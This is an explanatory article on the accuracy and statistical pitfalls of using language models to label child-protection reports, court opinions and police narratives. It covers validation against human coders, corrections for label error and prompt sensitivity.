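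If a report contained evidence on both sides, the model had to base its label on whether cooperation had emerged over the overall course of events. If the report mentioned only "the parents", the model had to apply the statement to both. Stoll and colleagues also discuss disguised compliance, in which parents hide their opposition behind apparent agreement. A caseworker who is deceived will describe a cooperative parent, and no reader of the report could correct the error.

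### Why reading the whole report helped

The group's earlier attempt used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software selects the passages that seem relevant to a question and gives the model only those. It reached 80% accuracy. The errors showed that the method could not reconcile contradictory evidence or follow a change over the reporting period. To judge whether a parent became more cooperative, a model needs the passages on both the early refusal and the later improvement, in the right order, but retrieval can miss a passage or lose the order.

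The new method gave the model the full report and asked it to work through the evidence. The researchers tried three sizes of Qwen3.

| Method | Both parents | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 123 billion parameters | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Reasoning, 32 billion | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Reasoning, largest model | 89% | 93% | 85% |

The comparison does not show which change produced the improvement, because the model, the prompt and the amount of text all changed at once. Running the same Qwen3 models on full reports without reasoning would have separated these effects. Still, a very small model that read whole reports matched a retrieval model about thirty times its size. With reports of about five pages, retrieval saved little and probably left out useful evidence.

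Model size affected accuracy more here than it did for the Michigan labels that mostly require finding a stated fact. On those labels, Qi and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to much larger ones. For its extra accuracy, the largest model tested on the Zurich reports needed 192 gigabytes of graphics memory and 45 seconds per report, or about 375 hours for the whole collection. Stoll and colleagues estimate that people would need 5,000 hours at ten minutes per report.

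### How two experts checked 100 reports

Two reviewers with graduate training in social work and experience in child protection each classified both parents in 100 reports. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the resulting 200 labels served as the reference. An accuracy of 89% therefore means 22 errors, and that percentage has a margin of roughly four points either way.

The researchers chose the 100 reports using existing labels. They list 20 reports with both parents flagged, 20 with neither, 15 with only the mother and 15 with only the father. None of the published tables accounts for the other 30. The largest model flagged 38 mothers and 36 fathers across all 100 reports, while the listed groups contain 35 of each. If that model's labels defined the groups, nearly all of the other 30 reports had neither parent flagged. The mix of flagged and unflagged parents affects the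 headline accuracy, because the model's "not flagged" labels were right more often than its flags.

The paper also describes one set of errors in two incompatible ways. It calls five fathers missed cases of non-cooperation and, a sentence later, false positives. The first description is probably right, because the paper elsewhere counts the larger group in its table as cases of cooperation. The second would also mean that the model flagged 62 mothers and 64 fathers as uncooperative, far more than the sampling plan suggests. If the first is right, the model missed 3 of 37 uncooperative mothers and 5 of 31 uncooperative fathers, and wrongly flagged 4 of 63 other mothers and 10 of 69 other fathers. The claim that reasoning halved the rate of false alarms, from 25% to 12%, would then be about the share of uncooperative parents the model missed.

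Stoll and colleagues scored the model and both reviewers against the agreed labels, and found a kappa of 0.76 for the model and 0.88 and 0.80 for the reviewers. The reviewers wrote the agreed labels, so their scores partly measure agreement with themselves. A fairer comparison is between the model's agreement with each reviewer and the reviewers' agreement with each other before their discussion.

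| Kappa between | Mothers | Fathers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Model and reviewer 1 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Model and reviewer 2 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Model and agreed labels | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

For mothers, the model's labels matched each reviewer's as well as the two reviewers' labels matched each other. The model did somewhat worse for fathers. With 100 reports, these differences are uncertain, but the table supports the conclusion that the model works about as well as a second expert more strongly for mothers than for fathers.

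Stoll and colleagues had earlier used language models to classify the type of maltreatment in a case. Perron and colleagues, a group that includes Stoll, report that the model's performance in that work exceeded the agreement among human reviewers by 10%. This is possible because a model applies one written definition the same way to every report, while two people may understand it differently. Such consistency is particularly useful for a category such as neglect, which has no official definition in Switzerland, but it does not show that the model's definition matches what the caseworkers meant when they wrote the reports.

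### Mothers and fathers

The largest model classified cooperation correctly for 93% of mothers and 85% of fathers. Stoll and colleagues write that this gap persisted across model sizes, but the smallest model was slightly more accurate for fathers than for mothers. The gap was smaller among the human reviewers, who agreed with each other on 87% of mothers and 85% of fathers.

The researchers attribute the gap mainly to how caseworkers write. Earlier studies found that child-protection services treat the mother as the main contact and the father as peripheral. Workers contact mothers sooner and more often, and much of what they know about fathers is second-hand. They also tend to describe fathers simply as cooperative or uncooperative, and to be more tolerant when a mother who is the only carer does not cooperate. Sparse, second-hand accounts are harder for anyone to classify.

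This explains the reviewers' difficulty well, but it may not fully explain the model's. The model agreed less with each reviewer about fathers than the reviewers agreed with each other, although all of them had the same text. Swapping "mother" and "father" in otherwise identical reports would show whether the model treats them differently.

The model's flags were less reliable for fathers than for mothers. The experts disagreed with 10 of the 36 flags on fathers (28%) and 4 of the 38 on mothers (11%).

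The model flagged mothers as uncooperative in 17.5% of all 29,770 reports and fathers in 18.3%. The validation results allow a rough correction. If the flags in the sample were typical, about 550 of the 5,261 flags on mothers and 1,500 of the 5,483 on fathers were wrong. The experts also found non-cooperation in 3 of the 62 mothers and 5 of the 64 fathers in the sample whom the model had not flagged. At those rates, the model missed about 1,200 reports of uncooperative mothers and 1,900 of uncooperative fathers. After both corrections, the share is about the same for mothers and fathers, at just under 20%.

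These estimates are based on a handful of errors and could be off by several percentage points. The sample also contained too many reports in which the model flagged both parents, and such reports may be easier to judge. Stoll and colleagues advise caution in comparing mothers with fathers. The uncorrected totals look reasonable only because misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

### When silence counts as cooperation

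The reviewers had trouble separating reports that showed cooperation from reports that had no information about it. Caseworkers tend to document resistance because it worries them, and mention cooperation only in passing. The researchers therefore merged "cooperation present or emerged" and "no evidence" into a single category for reports that document no lack of cooperation.

With all three categories, the largest model's accuracy was 78% and its kappa was 0.65. Merging cooperation and silence raised these to 89% and 0.76. In a set of 200 labels, that is a drop from 44 errors to 22, so half of the original errors were confusions between those two categories. The scores rose because the merger removed a distinction on which the model's and the reviewers' labels often differed, not because the model read the reports any better.

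The merger is reasonable if the aim is to find documented problems, but it means an unflagged record can describe either a father who worked closely with the caseworker for two years or one whom nobody managed to reach. The second kind of record is probably more common for fathers, since workers have less contact with them. A researcher who treated unflagged parents as cooperative when testing whether cooperation shortens a case would be mixing engaged parents with absent ones.

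In any case, when a file doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that it was absent. Witte points out in *Case File Analyses in Child Protection Research* that people create case files to communicate, document procedures and justify what they did, and researchers later use them to answer other questions. Even important matters are often missing. The news site Social Work Today reported on a study of files from five Swiss child-protection agencies in which the caseworker's report recorded the child's own view only 48% of the time, which does not mean that the other children had no view.

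Keeping "no evidence" as a separate result would avoid the problem. Anyone using the data could then see its lower accuracy and how many parents the reports contain no information about.

### From one report to a whole case

If one flagged report is enough to label a parent uncooperative, a cooperative parent with more reports is more likely to be mislabelled. Suppose the model wrongly flags a cooperative parent in a share *f* of reports, and errors in different reports are independent. The chance of at least one wrong flag in *n* reports is then 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 5% and five reports, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

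| False alarms per report | 1 report | 2 reports | 3 reports | 5 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |

The average Zurich case has 2.4 reports, and a ten-year case would have about five. The corrected totals above imply false-alarm rates of about 2% per report for mothers and 6% for fathers. At 6%, the rule would wrongly flag more than a quarter of fathers who cooperated throughout a ten-year case.

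Errors in one family's reports are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same social worker may write all the reports, reuse passages and describe the father in the same ambiguous way each time. If the model always made the same mistake about the same father, the error rate for the case would stay at 6%. The real rate probably lies between 6% and the rate expected if errors were independent.

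Longer cases have a higher risk of a false flag under this rule because they give the model more chances to make a mistake. A study of whether uncooperative parents stay in the system longer would therefore find some connection even if none existed. The rule also discards the change over time that the model had to work out within each report. A mother who refused help in 2010 and cooperated in every later report gets the same label as one who never cooperated.

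Flagging a case when any one report is flagged misses fewer uncooperative parents. If the model finds 80% of uncooperative reports and a parent was uncooperative in two reports, it has a 4% chance of missing both. With five reports and a 5% error rate on each, requiring two flagged reports would cut the chance of a false flag from 23% to about 2%, but it would miss parents who resisted only briefly and could never flag a case with a single report.

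The published case totals are hard to reconcile with the rule. The study reports flags for the mother in 17.6% of cases and for the father in 18.8%, almost the same as the shares of individual reports. If flags were spread randomly across reports, about a third of cases would have at least one for the mother. The 5,261 flagged reports on mothers would also have to come from only 2,153 cases, or 2.4 each, which is the average number of reports per case. Perhaps nearly every report in a flagged case was flagged, which would mean the label hardly changed over time. Or the researchers may have counted cases in another way, such as using one report per case, which would produce about these shares. They have published their code, so other researchers may be able to find out how they counted.

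### Following a family's goals from note to note

The Canadian study by Moon and colleagues tracked change in much smaller steps. Their agency wanted to know why some families stayed involved for so long. The researchers first used topic modelling, which groups texts with similar content, on the case notes and service plans. They and agency staff merged the topics into twelve themes, such as custody and legal matters or medical and mental health. Llama 3.1 then marked which themes appeared in each note of 100 cases, and the researchers plotted the themes over the life of a case. They checked only some of the theme labels by hand.

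The plots show cases drifting away from their plans. In cases that lasted up to about a year, roughly half of the notes in each period concerned an activity in the plan. In the longest cases, that share fell in the second half of the case and recovered only briefly when workers wrote a new plan. Notes about health, drug use and criminal matters outside the plan became more common. The model could follow these broad themes, but it took the first author's labels to show that they lay outside the plan. The model wrongly marked 38% of the irrelevant notes in the longest cases as relevant, which would have hidden much of the drift. At that error rate, a rule that counted a goal as under way if any one note indicated it would have been useless, because a typical family has dozens of notes.

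Some of the difficulty came from the question itself. One plan called for the agency to send separated parents to a mediator, but they could not agree, so the caseworker reluctantly began arranging the children's visits. Two authors who work at the agency explained that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, since mediation was outside the worker's job, while frontline workers might count it because such help builds trust with a family. In another case, a parent was supposed to practise age-appropriate parenting during visits but kept cancelling them. The first few cancellations looked harmless, and only after several was it clear that the parent was not meeting the goal. A model that labels each note separately cannot detect this pattern. The Zurich reports have an advantage here because they look back over about two years, and a social worker has already identified such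 patterns.

Two agency staff members who co-authored the study suggested that a future version of the tool could detect when notes depart from the plan and prompt the worker to reconsider the goals. They also wanted more detailed themes, with drug use separate from counselling, because families need different help for each. The study did not interview the caseworkers who wrote the notes.

A model that wrongly rates a parent can do more harm than one that wrongly prompts a worker to look again at a plan. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which child-welfare tools used a family's cooperativeness to predict the risk of maltreatment. ZHAW, the university where Stoll works, has been developing decision-support prototypes with the Canton of Zurich's youth office since July 2025. According to ZHAW's *AI for Child Protection*, the project will use administrative data and case notes to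 predict whether an intervention will succeed, check the predictions for bias and test three designs with professionals. If the project used a cooperation label as an input, a wrong label for a father could affect which help his family is offered.

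## Court opinions coded by language models for legal research

Court opinions are easier to study than child-protection files. Most are public, so researchers can send them to any company's model. Legal scholars have also labelled them by hand for decades, so researchers have many reference labels for testing a model.

Two collections supply most of these labels. The Supreme Court Database, which Harold Spaeth began in the 1980s, covers the Court's decisions since 1946. Donald Songer's database covers a random sample of about 23,000 opinions issued from 1925 to 2002 by the US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts directly below the Supreme Court. Coders read each opinion and record details such as the kind of dispute, the types of party and the outcome.

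Codebooks for court opinions can include rules for labeling a decision's political direction. The coder identifies the type of case and the winning side, then looks up the label. A win for the defendant in a criminal case is liberal, and a win for the taxpayer in a federal tax case is conservative, whoever the taxpayer is. Political scientists use these labels to study, for example, whether judges vote differently depending on who else sits on the panel.

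### Giving a model the human codebook

Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, tested language models on a labelling task that people find hard. Legal historians distinguish "formal" reasoning, which applies rules mechanically, from "grand" reasoning, which weighs the social, political and economic consequences. Four law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither. After weeks of practice and revisions to the codebook, their agreement was 0.63 on a coefficient similar to kappa.

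GPT-4, given the same definitions as the students, found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it marked formal were formal. It often found statutory interpretation in paragraphs that contained none. The researchers then fine-tuned several small models by training them further on the students' labels. The best was LEGAL-BERT, an older model trained on legal text. Its F1 score, averaged over the three categories, was 0.70, against 0.22 for GPT-4.

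GPT-4's average of 0.22 is probably too low, because its published scores for the three categories (0.44, 0.36 and 0.58) average 0.46. The calculation may have counted answers outside those categories as extra categories with a score of zero. Fine-tuning still gave clearly better results.

*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on a much larger scale, using 260 multiple-choice tasks built from the Spaeth and Songer databases. In the revised version of the paper, the best commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered 78% correctly, while a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters reached 88%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 40%. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, did no better than that strategy on 58 tasks.

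Fine-tuning needs hand-labelled examples, and estimates of how many vary. The 2025 conference version of *LAWMA* gives a few dozen to a few hundred, and the revised version gives a few hundred to a thousand. The examples also have to match the task. Tuning a model only on appeals-court labels raised its score on the Supreme Court tasks from 50% to 64%, but a model tuned on labels from both courts scored 25 points higher than that.

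Newer models seem to need less fine-tuning to label legal philosophy in court opinions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three law-trained annotators, who answered 14 questions about each of 220 Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion followed strict rules or considered practical consequences. Two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time on average. Without fine-tuning, models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The models also answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators disagreed.

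This test differed from the 2023 one because the models labelled whole opinions and normally read the Court's opinion and the dissent together, as the annotators had. It also set a low standard, because when two trained readers disagree on three answers in ten, a model that does as well as they do still produces labels that another expert would often reject.

### A database of 440,000 appeals-court opinions

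Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, labelled every published Courts of Appeals opinion from 1892 to 2025, about 440,000 in all. They used the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without fine-tuning. The run took about a week and cost about $3,000. They estimate that people would have needed more than 100 years of full-time work to do the same labelling at half an hour per case.

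The method avoids asking the model whether a decision was liberal or conservative. If an environmental group challenges a government regulation, for example, people might call either outcome liberal. The researchers broke the label into facts that the opinion states:

1. They cleaned the digitised text, separated majority opinions from dissents, and matched the judges' names to biographical records.
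2. In a first pass, the model recorded the outcome, the broad issue area and the types of party.
3. In a second pass, the model received a list of interests for that issue area, such as "taxpayer" or "criminal defendant". It chose the one the case turned on and recorded whether that party had brought the appeal.
4. A short program worked out the direction from the codebook's rules. If a taxpayer appealed and the court reversed the decision, the taxpayer won, and the program recorded "conservative".

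The researchers did this separately with Songer's codebook and the Supreme Court codebook. They developed the prompts mainly on 226 cases they had coded by hand.

They then compared the results with Songer's hand-coded cases. The model matched the human label on 90% of broad issue areas, about 85% of party types and 87% of outcomes. It matched 82% of ideological directions, compared with 62% in an earlier machine-learning study. Accuracy on direction was 93% in criminal cases but 67% in labour cases, where a union may be defending workers against a company in one case and fighting one of its own members in another. It was lowest, at 55%, in a small group of miscellaneous cases. Accuracy was only 54% on the more than 200 detailed issue codes.

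Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on some of the same labels and reported how often Songer's human coders agreed with each other. The comparison with the new database is rough because the test cases differ and because Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec counted a match with either code as correct when Songer had given a case two issue codes.

| Label | Two human coders agree | Fine-tuned model, 8 billion | 2026 database, no fine-tuning |
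|---|---|---|---|
| Broad issue area | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| Outcome | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| Ideological direction | 94% | 81% | 82% |

Breaking the label into facts did about as well on direction as training on thousands of examples. Both methods fell well short of the agreement between human coders.

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec argue that many of the model's apparent errors are reasonable differences of opinion. As evidence they compare the model's labels and those of Songer's coders with the federal courts' administrative records, which are independent of both. The model matched these records slightly more often than the coders did on outcomes (88.9% against 88.3%) and on the issue area of civil cases (87.0% against 85.6%), but much less often on the issue area of appeals from government agencies (57% against 83%). The argument is convincing for outcomes and most issue areas, but weaker for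 ideological direction, which the administrative records do not contain and on which the human coders seldom disagreed.

The direction label was right in 82% of cases, but all four of the facts behind it were right in only 68%. In the other 14%, at least one fact was wrong but the rules still produced the right direction, for instance because the model had filed a dispute under the wrong issue area and both areas had similar rules. Someone using the database to find cases on a particular subject would therefore meet more errors than someone using only the direction label.

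The same model also gave different answers when the researchers ran it through other hosting providers. Individual labels such as outcome and direction matched exactly only 80% to 85% of the time, although overall accuracy changed by no more than two or three percentage points. The database is therefore more reliable for counting cases than for looking up an individual case.

In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) used language models to sort about 2.9 million individual sentences from Supreme Court and Texas criminal opinions into six roles, such as fact, rule or conclusion. Part of the Texas collection already had human labels. The researchers reviewed these labels selectively, rereading in context the sentences where a model disagreed with them.

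### Predicting a decision from its own findings

A label can record what a court decided or predict what it will decide. These are easy to confuse when the model reads a document that the court wrote after deciding the case. Researchers tested eight language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 15,406 disputed workers' compensation cases from the North Carolina Industrial Commission, which decides whether injured employees should receive benefits. A person read the award in each case and recorded whether the employee had won. The researchers then gave the models one of two other parts of the record and asked who had won.

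None of the language models did well with the list of issues for the hearing, which states what the two sides disagree about. They did worse than conventional classifiers trained on 80% of the cases. With the findings of fact, the language models generally scored above 0.8 on accuracy, precision and recall, and did as well as the trained classifiers or better.

The researchers suggest that the findings contain more information, and they assume that an employer could know the same facts before the hearing. But the commission writes its findings after hearing the evidence, to explain its decision. Suppose an employee's doctor blames a back injury on lifting boxes, and the employer's doctor blames an old condition. Before the hearing, nobody knows which doctor the commission will believe. A finding that the lifting caused the injury settles that question and usually most of the case, so a model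 that reads the finding is working out the result from the commission's reasons for it.

This could be a useful way to label old decisions, though the award would be a better source. An insurer deciding whether to contest a new claim has only the documents that exist at that stage. The scores for the issues list are closer to what the insurer could expect, but they also come from decided cases. A fair test would use claim forms and medical reports written before the hearing.

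A model can also give the right result because the case was in its training data. Zheng and colleagues gave their models the facts and the main legal question from 110 Supreme Court cases, without the opinions or judges' names. The models matched the Court's decision 91% of the time, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. The North Carolina researchers checked for recall by removing names and dates and asking two of their models to identify the cases, which neither could do. That makes recall an unlikely explanation for their results, but the check does not address the problem of the answer being in the text.

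### How label errors change a statistic

If 10% of opinions have some feature, a model with 90% recall and 90% specificity reports 18%, and half of its positive labels are false. The Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier, written with specificity, recovers the true share:

(0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

Errors also shrink real differences. If the feature appears in 10% of one court's opinions and 20% of another's, the same model will label 18% and 26% of them as having it. The gap falls from ten percentage points to eight, and the second court's rate appears to be less than one and a half times the first's, when it is actually twice as high.

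The opposite problem arises when the model is less accurate for one group. If both courts have a true share of 10% but specificity is 90% for one and 85% for the other, the measured shares are 18% and 22.5%, and a researcher would report a difference that does not exist. Comparisons over time carry the same risk. In the Courts of Appeals database, accuracy on the broad issue area fell by about seven percentage points between the 1920s and about 1980.

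### Combining a hand-labelled sample with model labels

Some newer methods do not require the researcher to know recall and specificity. People label a random sample of the records, the model labels all of them, and the researcher uses the sample to measure how far the model's labels lead the result astray. Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed one such method in 2023, called design-based supervised learning. To estimate a share, it works as follows:

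1. Draw a random sample, with a known chance of selection for each record, and have people label it.
2. Use the sample to learn how to guess the human label from the model's label and other information, such as the court and the year.
3. Make this guess for every record.
4. For each record in the sample, subtract the guess from the human label, divide by the chance of selection, and add the result to the guess.
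5. Average the adjusted values over all the records.

If the researcher sampled one record in 100, a record with a guess of 0.5 and a human label of 0 would get an adjusted value of 0.5 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5. This value makes no sense as a label, but the average is correct because each sampled record also represents 99 others that nobody checked. The same adjustment works in a regression, a statistical model that relates an outcome to several factors. Because the guesses can depend on the court or the year, the method can use the sample efficiently when the model's accuracy varies.

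The model's labels do not always make an estimate much more precise. If people label 1,000 of the 100,000 opinions from the example above, they typically mark 100 as positive where the model marks 180, so the researcher subtracts eight points from the model's overall 18% and gets 10%. The margin of error is about 1.9 points, the same as the hand labels would give alone. A method called PPI++ gives the model's labels only as much weight as their accuracy justifies, here about half. This reduces the margin to 1.5 points, as if people had labelled about 1,600 opinions. If the model had recall and specificity of 98%, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 5,000 hand labels alone.

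Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec applied three corrections of this type to their own findings, using Songer's cases as the sample. One finding is that judges cast fewer "aligned" votes on panels with appointees of both parties than on panels of one party. A vote is aligned when a Democratic appointee votes for a liberal result or a Republican appointee votes for a conservative one. The table shows the drop in aligned votes in percentage points.

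| Judge on a mixed panel | No correction | Egami's method | PPI++ | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the party minority | 4.8 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| In the party majority | 2.3 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The drop appears with every method and is always larger for the minority, but for judges in the majority the largest estimate is more than three times the smallest.

Another finding mostly lost its statistical significance after correction. Panels with more Democratic appointees tend to favour the weaker party, such as an individual against a company. The codebook sometimes counts a win for the weaker party as conservative, as when a taxpayer beats the government. In the uncorrected results, the tendency reversed in such cases, with strong statistical significance in all four versions of the analysis. Only one of the 12 corrected tests was significant at the 5% level. The original significance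 levels were therefore misleading, but the corrected tests don't show that the reversal is false, because some of them had fewer than 800 hand-labelled cases.

The corrections are also valid only if the hand-labelled sample represents all the records. Songer's cases end in 2002, so the corrections would miss any new kind of labelling error in later opinions.

### When the prompt decides the finding

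Researchers who use a language model have to choose the model, the prompt and the codebook, and each choice can change the result. Researchers call this problem "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, in which someone tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen without intent to mislead, because someone who tries one reasonable prompt doesn't know what the others would have shown.

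Thalken and colleagues wanted to know what share of the paragraphs that interpret a statute use formal reasoning. They gave GPT-4 three prompts, all based on the same codebook. Readers can work out how much the prompt mattered in this test from the published precision and recall.

| Source of the labels | Formal share of interpretive paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Law students | 37% |
| Fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT | 35% |
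| GPT-4, given examples | 51% |
| GPT-4, given definitions | 61% |
| GPT-4, told to reason in steps | 79% |

The students found grand reasoning more common than formal reasoning in these paragraphs. But with two of the three prompts, GPT-4's labels would have led a historian to the clear conclusion that formal reasoning dominated. When Thalken and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on opinions from 1870 to 2014, the results matched the accepted history, with formal reasoning declining after 1905 and returning in the 1980s.

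Newer models are probably less sensitive to prompt wording, but the choice of prompt still matters when the text contains little information. The North Carolina researchers tried 17 prompts on three models. Two of the models gave similar results with nearly all the prompts when they were given the findings of fact, but results varied much more when the models were given only the issues.

The choice of codebook can affect the results as much as the prompt does. In the Courts of Appeals database, all-Democratic panels favoured the weaker party 9.5 percentage points more often than all-Republican panels when the model used Songer's codebook, and 5.4 points more often when it used the Supreme Court codebook. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec publish both figures so that readers can compare them.

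Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the prompt that is most accurate on hand-labelled cases before they see how it affects the result. Using a random hand-labelled sample to correct the estimate gives stronger protection. If the sample is large enough, a poor prompt then mainly widens the margin of error rather than biasing the estimate.

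## Police incident narratives and choosing which records people read

A random sample of hand labels can correct a total but not the individual records. Someone has to read a record to correct it, so an agency that cannot read them all has to choose which to read. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) tested a way to make that choice for police reports. They asked a model the same question several times and proposed that people read the reports where its answers varied or indicated a problem.

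The reports came from Boston, where officers write a short narrative after they stop or observe someone. The police department publishes these narratives with names removed, so the researchers could send them to a commercial model. The 32,218 narratives date from June 2015 to December 2023 and have a median length of 81 words. The researchers hoped the method would eventually show how often police deal with vulnerable people, because existing figures vary widely. One review they cite found that the share of calls involving people with mental disorders ranged from 1% in dispatchers' codes to 6% in surveys of officers and 9% in fieldworkers' observations.

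### Labelling the Boston narratives

The codebook covered mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness, with three possible labels for each. "Positive" meant clear evidence, "inconclusive" meant suggestive evidence with other possible explanations, and "negative" covered everything else. For homelessness, a person telling an officer that he is homeless counts as positive, but a person sleeping in public counts as inconclusive, because he may have a home and have passed out drunk.

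The researchers tested two versions of Meta's Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. One prompt quoted the codebook word for word. For the Llama models, they also wrote a custom prompt and revised it as they found mistakes. The choice of prompt greatly changed the smaller model's labels. On 4,000 random narratives, it marked 26.5% positive for alcohol dependence with the codebook prompt and 0.5% with the custom one.

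The custom prompt also changed a definition from the codebook. The codebook counts Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) as positive evidence only if the person is clearly still drinking or not in remission, but the custom prompt lists AA without that condition. In one narrative, a man says he is in AA and hopes to meet a girl, possibly for drinks. The human coders worked from the codebook, so on records like this one a model could follow its prompt exactly and still count as wrong.

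Those two coders had never labelled police narratives and did not work with vulnerable people. They labelled 500 narratives separately, and the researchers settled their disagreements, which affected about 10% of narratives for three of the vulnerabilities and 23.6% for substance misuse. The researchers had chosen the 500 to include plenty of positive and inconclusive records, which are rare in the full collection. To save money, they ran GPT-4o only on these 500 and only with the codebook prompt.

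### Agreement between runs as a sign of confidence

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model ten times on each record, with the same prompt each time.
2. Count how many runs gave each label.
3. Set aside the records that all ten runs labelled negative.
4. Have people read the rest.

This way of choosing records relies on random variation between runs. If a narrative is clearly unrelated to homelessness, nearly every run will give the same answer. In a borderline case, small random differences can change the answer. The Boston results fit this account. For every model and prompt, the ten answers varied less on narratives where the model's majority label matched the human one.

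| Model and prompt | Share of the 500 narratives with ten negative answers | Share of those that people also labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, codebook | 49–63% | 98.9–100% |
| Llama 70B, custom | 51–72% | 98–100% |
| Llama 8B, custom | 52–71% | 95–99% |

Across the four vulnerabilities, GPT-4o's unanimous negatives matched the human labels between 98.9% (homelessness) and 100% (mental ill health) of the time.

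GPT-4o's other labels were less reliable. When all ten runs said "positive", people agreed 91% of the time for homelessness and 90% for substance misuse, but few narratives were labelled positive in all ten runs. When all ten said "inconclusive", people rarely agreed more than 70% to 80% of the time. For substance misuse, GPT-4o gave "inconclusive" to 48 narratives that people had labelled negative. Relins and colleagues suggest treating "inconclusive" as a sign the model is unsure and sending those records to a person, however consistent the runs are.

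The figures for negatives look better than they are. Each is based on roughly 250 to 315 narratives, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. Negatives are also easy to get right when positives are rare. In the random sample of 4,000 narratives, the larger Llama model labelled 96% negative for alcohol dependence, so a program that marked every narrative negative would have agreed with that model 96% of the time. An experienced police officer or social worker might also notice signs of vulnerability that both the model and the two novices who labelled the records missed, and the study would have counted those records as correct negatives.

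### The same method on British police logs

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) applied a similar method to 2,977 incident logs from one area of an unnamed British force. Control-room staff and officers write these logs during an incident, in shorthand and under pressure. The logs had to stay on a secure computer that was not powerful enough to run a large model, so Relins and Birks fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 example answers that GPT-4o mini had written about the Boston data.

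The model read each text five times. A text counted as "no evidence" if at least three runs found no evidence and fewer than two found strong evidence. One reviewer then checked the model's labels on 250 texts.

| Vulnerability | "No evidence" correct | "Uncertain" correct | "Strong evidence" correct | Incidents with any evidence, raw | Incidents with any evidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
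| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The "no evidence" labels were again reliable, even with a small model and a different kind of record. The "uncertain" labels were mostly wrong, usually because the model read too much into a detail. It took a hotel stay as a sign of homelessness, a hospital visit as a sign of mental ill health, and drinking as a sign of drug misuse. The raw counts were too high for every vulnerability, and more than three times too high for homelessness.

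Mental ill health was the exception among the negative labels, with five of 131 wrong. The miss rate may be lower in the rest of the collection. Only 40 of the 250 sampled texts came from logs in which the model had found nothing, and most of the others were chosen because it had flagged some vulnerability. People with one such problem often have another.

The researchers also compared the labels with flags control-room staff had attached to the incidents. Staff had flagged 358 incidents for mental ill health, and in 121 of those the model found no evidence in the text. Another 220 incidents had strong evidence but no flag. When the researchers read some of the mismatches, the flagged incidents were often prank calls or dropped calls, while the unflagged ones mentioned suicide attempts or named conditions. An agency therefore cannot assume that checking labels against its existing database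 fields will reveal a model's mistakes.

Relins and Birks conclude that the method can produce defensible totals after correction, but that nobody should use it to prioritise individual cases. This is compatible with the Boston paper's earlier proposal to let a model screen out negatives, because that proposal was meant for researchers' counts. If a police force used the same filter to decide which callers get a follow-up visit, setting a record aside would mean deciding not to look at that person's case.

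### What the filter saves and what it loses

Suppose an agency has 100,000 records and a person needs two minutes to read one. Reading them all would take 3,333 hours. If the model's runs agree on a negative label for 80% of the records, people read only the other 20,000, which takes 667 hours. The agency also has people check a random 1% of the 80,000 records labeled negative, which is 800 records and about 27 hours. The total is about 693 hours, roughly a fifth of the time needed to read every record.

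If 1% of the set-aside records are wrong, 800 people or incidents are in the wrong pile. The random check will include about eight of them, which is enough to suggest that the error rate is nearer 1% than 5%, but the other 792 will stay in the wrong pile.

How serious it is to miss 800 positives depends on how many there were to find. If 5,000 of the 100,000 records are really positive, the filter has discarded 16% of them before anyone starts reading. If only 1,000 are, it has discarded 80%, although 99% of its negative labels are still correct. An agency should therefore ask what share of the real cases the filter discards, because it can't tell this from the accuracy of the negative labels.

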